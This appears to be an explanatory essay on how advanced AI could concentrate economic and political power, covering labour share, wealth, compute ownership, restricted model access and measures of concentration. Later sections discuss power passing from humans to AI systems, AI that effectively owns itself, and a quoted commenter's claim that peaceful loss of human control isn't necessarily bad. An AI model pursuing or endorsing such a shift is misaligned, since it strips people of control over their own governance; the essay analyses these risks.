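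Whether accumulating capital raises or lowers capital's share of income depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily firms replace workers with machines when their relative prices change. The share rises if the elasticity is above one and falls if it is below one. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a reply to the essay, reports that most estimates are well below one. Trammell and Patel agree, and cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies. But those estimates are for machines that needed operators, so they are weak evidence about machines that run without them.

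Sceptics would do better to ask whether people would keep buying things made by humans. Trammell and Patel's argument requires each human product to have a machine-made alternative close enough that people don't shift their spending to the human version as the machine version becomes plentiful, but it doesn't require machines to take over every job. If families with cheap robots spent most of their new income on human musicians and teachers, labour's share could rise. Restrepo's model rules this out by assuming that enough compute can make up for any missing human touch, which is doubtful, at least for musicians.

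The figures show little sign of a collapse in labour's share so far. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60% of American GDP for over a century. Trammell and Patel report that capital's share in developed countries has usually been between 20% and 40%. Capital's share recently reached 44% in American business outside farming, though it is lower and has changed less in the economy as a whole. Even a clear drop in labour's share would not necessarily mean that workers had become poorer. If it fell from 60% to 56%, total labour income would still rise as long as output grew by more than about 7%.

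Wealth is distributed much less equally than income, so a shift from wages to capital would matter a great deal. In the Federal Reserve's figures, the poorer half of American households held about 3.5% of household wealth in 1989 and about 2.5% in 2025, a fall of more than a quarter. Over the same period, their wealth rose from about $0.7 trillion to about $4 trillion, which is slightly more than double after inflation. Because the number of households also grew, their wealth per household rose by roughly half after inflation.

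Wealth that would benefit from AI is even more concentrated. According to Trammell and Patel, the richest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded stock and the bottom half own 1%. About half of that poorer half's wealth is real estate, mostly their homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to an automated economy. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt.

Suppose the poorer half of a country earns 15% of all income, almost entirely in wages, and owns 1% of the capital. If wages vanished and all income went to the owners of capital, the poorer half's share would fall to 1%. Total income would have to grow fifteenfold for it to receive as much as before. If Restrepo is right that wages don't vanish, the poorer half would exceed its old income much sooner.

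Once most income comes from capital, small differences in returns add up. Suppose one family has 900 and another 100, and after spending, the larger fortune grows by 8% a year and the smaller by 5%. Fifty years later, the poorer family has 1,147, more than eleven times what it started with, but its share has fallen from 10% to 2.6%. Trammell and Patel warn that a family which squandered its fortune could essentially never recover, which is plausible for its share of total wealth. But they also say that wages might be very high even under full automation, in which case the family could save enough to regain its former level of wealth.

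They expect poor countries to lose position in a similar way. These countries have grown quickly by importing equipment that makes their workers more productive, but they can't catch up this way when workers no longer matter. Owning natural resources wouldn't let the poorest countries catch up either, because all the world's natural resources together earn only about 5% of world income. In a world economy a hundred times as large, however, 5% would be five times the whole world's income today. Poor countries may therefore be much better able to provide clean water and hospitals, even with little prospect of catching up.

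### When a small lead grows by itself

In the cases so far, positions have diverged because people save or invest differently, but growth itself can also widen a lead. Suppose two countries follow the same growth path, but one is slightly ahead. If output grows exponentially, at a constant percentage rate, the leader's share never changes. If the growth rate itself keeps rising, the leader always grows faster than the follower, so its share increases.

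The table compares output that grows exponentially (eᵗ) with output that grows faster than exponentially (e^(t²)). In both cases the leader is 0.1 units of time ahead.

| Time t | Leader's share, exponential | Leader's share, faster growth | Follower's output under faster growth (t = 1 is 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 55% | 1 |
| 3 | 52% | 65% | 2,981 |
| 10 | 52% | 88% | about 10⁴³ |

The follower loses share and gains output throughout. The last column also shows why the 88% can't be taken literally, since no economy could grow by a factor with 43 zeros. With this formula, a lead of 0.1 makes only a moderate difference before growth reaches absurd levels. But with a lead of one whole unit, the leader has 20 times the follower's output at t = 1 and about 150 times at t = 2, when the follower's own output has grown only twentyfold. Whether a six-month lead in AI would be decisive therefore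 depends on how much growth happens in six months.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* applies this reasoning to the United States, Britain and China. In the simplest version of its argument, the countries don't trade or learn from one another's technology. Copying technology would help followers catch up, so leaving it out makes the leader's advantage look larger than it would probably be. The paper also notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

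Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought suggests that a similar rise would give the United States a share of about 70%. The American share is already about a quarter, so it cannot rise eightfold, but the ratio of American output to everyone else's can. That ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, which is a share of 73%. Measured in shares, the same success would look smaller than Britain's only because the United States started with a larger share.

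Restrepo reaches a different conclusion about growth. When AI also does scientific research, output in his model grows at the rate

growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β)

where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If compute grows by 10% a year and β is 2, output grows by 15%. Growth is faster than without AI research but still exponential, so a leader's share would stay fixed. This result depends on his assumption that compute grows at a constant rate. If a country invested a fixed fraction of its output in new compute at a constant price, more output would buy more compute, which would raise output further. Growth would then accelerate, and leads would widen. Economists who disagree about whether AI will concentrate power between countries may therefore be disagreeing mainly about what limits the supply of chips.

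### Who has the computing power

Computing power is one of the few resources in this debate that researchers can count. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) measures it in H100 equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100 equivalents, while OpenAI's grew about fourfold. The 2024 figures below for the world and for everyone else are approximations based on the tripling.

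| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.4 million | 1.7 million |
| Everyone else | 6.3 million | 18.3 million |
| OpenAI's share | 6% | 8.5% |

Epoch AI puts OpenAI's share at the end of 2025 higher, at 10% to 15%, because it leaves out chips that customers had bought but not yet switched on. It calls its estimates for individual companies tentative. By either estimate, OpenAI's share rose while everyone else's combined compute nearly tripled over the year. About 1 million of OpenAI's 1.3 million gain can be attributed to growth in the total, and 0.3 million to its larger share.

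Epoch AI also describes what would happen if OpenAI and Anthropic together began with 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled it every year while the world total tripled. Within five years, they would have about 80% of the total, and everyone else would have 48 times as much compute as at the start. This growth would benefit everyone if compute were useful only for making things, but it might not if other laboratories had to win a race to survive.

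The projection is an illustration, and Epoch AI doubts that such growth could last. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year. Once the two companies used most of the world's compute, they could keep quadrupling their own only if the whole industry's compute quadrupled too. That would require AI to speed up economic growth dramatically.

Using compute is also different from controlling it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two thirds of the world's AI compute. Anthropic has agreed to rent a data centre with about 300,000 H100s from its competitor xAI. An index of compute in use would count all of it as Anthropic's, although xAI will partly decide what happens when the contract ends. Anthropic is in a better position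 than Ben was with Ana's bridge, because it has other suppliers.

### Cheaper capabilities and restricted ones

People who own no chips can still gain, because the price of a given capability falls. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reported that the cost of running a model that matches GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on one standard test fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Developers also publish *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI described these models in May 2026 as not far behind the leading ones in quality.

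Some prices have risen, however. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, and considers demand from OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. At that price, a university with a fixed budget could rent 23% fewer hours. If software also became twice as efficient, the university could still do about 54% more of the same work. Its absolute level of influence would therefore fall if measured in chip hours but rise if measured in completed tasks. But to train a model that competes with the leading ones, it would have to match companies whose budgets are growing fast.

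Whether last year's model is good enough depends on the task. It may translate a letter well however good the newest model is. Computer security is different, because attackers and defenders work against each other. Suppose a model that everybody can use finds 100 flaws in a bank's software. A stronger model, offered only to selected customers, finds those and 20 more. If the bank has only the weaker model, it can repair the 100, but anyone with the stronger one can still get in through the other 20. If the models improve until they find 200 and 240 flaws, the bank can repair twice as many, but the number left open also doubles, to 40.

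Stead and Hobbs call this situation asymmetric software access and list it among the ways AI could concentrate power. It could arise if one company or country gains a lead, gradually or in a sudden burst of progress, or if thieves or a government seize somebody else's system. Yet restricting access can also protect people. If the developer gives the stronger model to the bank first, the bank can repair all 120 flaws before criminals find them, whereas publishing the model would give it to everyone at once, including the criminals. Asking who chooses the people with access, and whether someone the developer turns away could get an equivalent elsewhere, is a better test than counting how many people have it.

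### Shares and thresholds made for AI

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, but that share depends on whether it counts what AI produces or what AI owns. National accounts credit the income from a machine to whoever owns it. If robots did 99% of the work and ordinary people owned all the robots, AI's share would be 99% by production and zero by ownership. Restrepo's vanishing labour share concerns production. Kulveit and colleagues also worry about control. They expect AI systems to make more and more economic decisions, and think some might effectively own themselves.

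Consumer spending as a share of GDP may be a better sign of how far the economy serves people. Kulveit and colleagues note that it is about 70% in the United States. If it fell to 10%, most economic activity would presumably be serving some other purpose. Smaller declines would be hard to interpret, because a surge in data centre construction lowers the share even if people still direct the construction and benefit from it later.

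Another approach describes the power each party has over each of the others. In 1957 Robert Dahl divided A's power over B into four parts: A's resources, the means by which A uses them, the range of B's actions that A can affect, and how much A changes the probability of each action. An AI company's resources might be money and compute, and its means might be research grants to a university. The range would include the university's choice of research topics. If grants raised the chance that its computer scientists worked on the company's preferred topic from 20% to 50%, the change in probability would be 30 percentage points. John Harsanyi later added what A gives up to exert influence and what B loses by refusing.

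A description like this lets everyone's influence grow, because the parties' power doesn't have to sum to one. But combining its parts into a single score can bring normalization back. Chips, grants and probabilities have different units, so people often rescale each one to give the lowest party 0, the highest 1 and the others something in between. Three firms with 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 chips then score 0, 0.5 and 1. They would get the same scores if each had a hundred times as many chips, and the smallest firm would score 0 even if it could do a great deal. Dividing each quantity by a fixed value from a base year, as Morris did for whole societies, keeps the growth visible.

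Stead and Hobbs use a threshold instead of an index. They define extreme AI-driven power concentration by three conditions:

- AI allows one actor or a small group to acquire power.
- That power severely disempowers a majority of people.
- The disempowerment becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

By this definition, a population with ten times its former income would still count as disempowered if it had permanently lost any say over how it was governed. An index of shares could also rise steeply without meeting the threshold, for example if one company captured most of the profits from AI but elections and courts still constrained it.

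The definition has no numbers, and it would be hard to apply in time to act. A regime that completely disempowers 40% of a population falls outside it, because 40% isn't a majority. Nobody can be certain that a new order is irreversible until people have tried and failed to reverse it. Vagueness matters less when the framework is used to choose which risks to work on, as Stead and Hobbs intend. An early warning would have to rely on earlier events, such as a government replacing soldiers who could refuse an order with machines that couldn't.

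The definition also excludes the case that most concerns Kulveit and colleagues, in which power could pass from humans to AI systems. They point out that much of the debate is instead about a small group of people gaining power over the rest. If a million independent AI systems each held a millionth of the world's wealth, the Herfindahl index would be 0.000001, close to its minimum, even though humans would own nothing. Anyone measuring concentration therefore has to report separately how much people hold.

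### Whether absolute gains are enough

Many people would accept a smaller share of a much richer world. If someone's income rises tenfold and she lives longer in better health, it isn't obvious that she loses anything when someone else's income rises a thousandfold. Trammell and Patel imagine quadrillionaires bidding up the price of the world's most beautiful beach while ignoring ordinary houses around Kansas City. She may still be unable to afford the beach, as she was before. A reader commenting on the essay *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* goes further, arguing that a peaceful loss of human control isn't necessarily bad.

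Governments may also be able to spread the gains. Trammell and Patel argue that as long as democracy lasts, redistribution should become easier, because the state would no longer need to let people keep large incomes to make them work hard. Voters also tend to consider inherited wealth less deserved than wages.

The usual reply is that people who can't defend their wealth may lose it. Kulveit and colleagues observe that states have seized property and revoked rights throughout history, but that even the worst of them needed people to work, fight and administer. A government that starved its population eventually undermined itself. Stead and Hobbs use the term "human redundancy" for the loss of this protection as machines replace workers, soldiers and officials.

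The seriousness of the threat depends partly on what people could fall back on. Suppose the state pays everyone ten times their old wage, and each year there is a 5% chance that the payments stop for good. The chance that they last 30 years is only 21%. Over those 30 years, people would still receive an average of about 157 years' worth of their old wage, compared with 30 from a perfectly secure job. If they could go back to work when the payments stopped, they might reasonably take the deal. If nobody needed their labour and they had no land, losing the payments could mean starving, and the high average would do little to make up for that risk. Restrepo's result that wages survive is therefore important to the optimists' case, and it is least secure where AI competes with people for land and energy.

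People without economic leverage don't always do badly. Most societies spend a great deal on young children, who produce nothing and can't vote. But the adults who care for them have votes and jobs, and can press the government on the children's behalf. If all humans were in the children's position, their security would depend on the values of whoever or whatever held power. The alignment of AI systems (whether they have the goals people intend them to have) therefore matters even to someone who cares only about absolute gains.

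Trammell and Patel suggest another source of leverage, the ability to cause destruction, which AI might spread even as people lose the power that comes from being necessary for production. In a comment on their essay, someone who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment* objects that engineered viruses threaten people far more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. If the threat did work, the state would have a reason to keep its human population small or confined. The objection seems right, and citizens who can bargain only by threatening a plague also endanger one another.

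The same comment lists what keeps states under human control: officials who think for themselves, soldiers who can refuse orders, the possibility of revolt, and elections. Automation weakens the first three directly. Elections may continue, but a government that loses has less reason to leave office if its police will obey it anyway. Trammell and Patel agree that nobody should assume democracy will survive by default. They think it can survive if people design institutions that give them a say that doesn't depend on their work.

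One proposal is to give people capital instead of payments. Trammell and Patel explain that in a simple model, a flat consumption tax with the proceeds shared equally would redistribute income without discouraging saving, but a few people could still end up owning all the capital. To prevent this, they favour a steeply progressive tax on capital itself, though it would slow growth and investors could avoid it by investing elsewhere. At a 5% return, an investor who puts all new investment in a low-tax country needs around a decade to hold twice as much there as in the high-tax country, but at a 100% return, one year is enough. Faster growth would therefore make the tax harder to collect unless governments cooperated.

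Even widespread ownership of capital might not last. The comment cites the argument that rapid technological change keeps creating new kinds of capital, and that AI systems would be better than people at spotting them early, so the human share of capital could fall to almost nothing. Index funds would offer only limited protection because they can buy only publicly traded assets. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% to 19% since 2000.

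Shares in a company give their owner more than a monthly payment does, including a vote and something to sell. But they are still only a claim that courts and police have to enforce. A judge who rules against the government needs officers to carry out the ruling, and if those officers are machines that obey only the government, the government can cancel a dividend as easily as a welfare payment.
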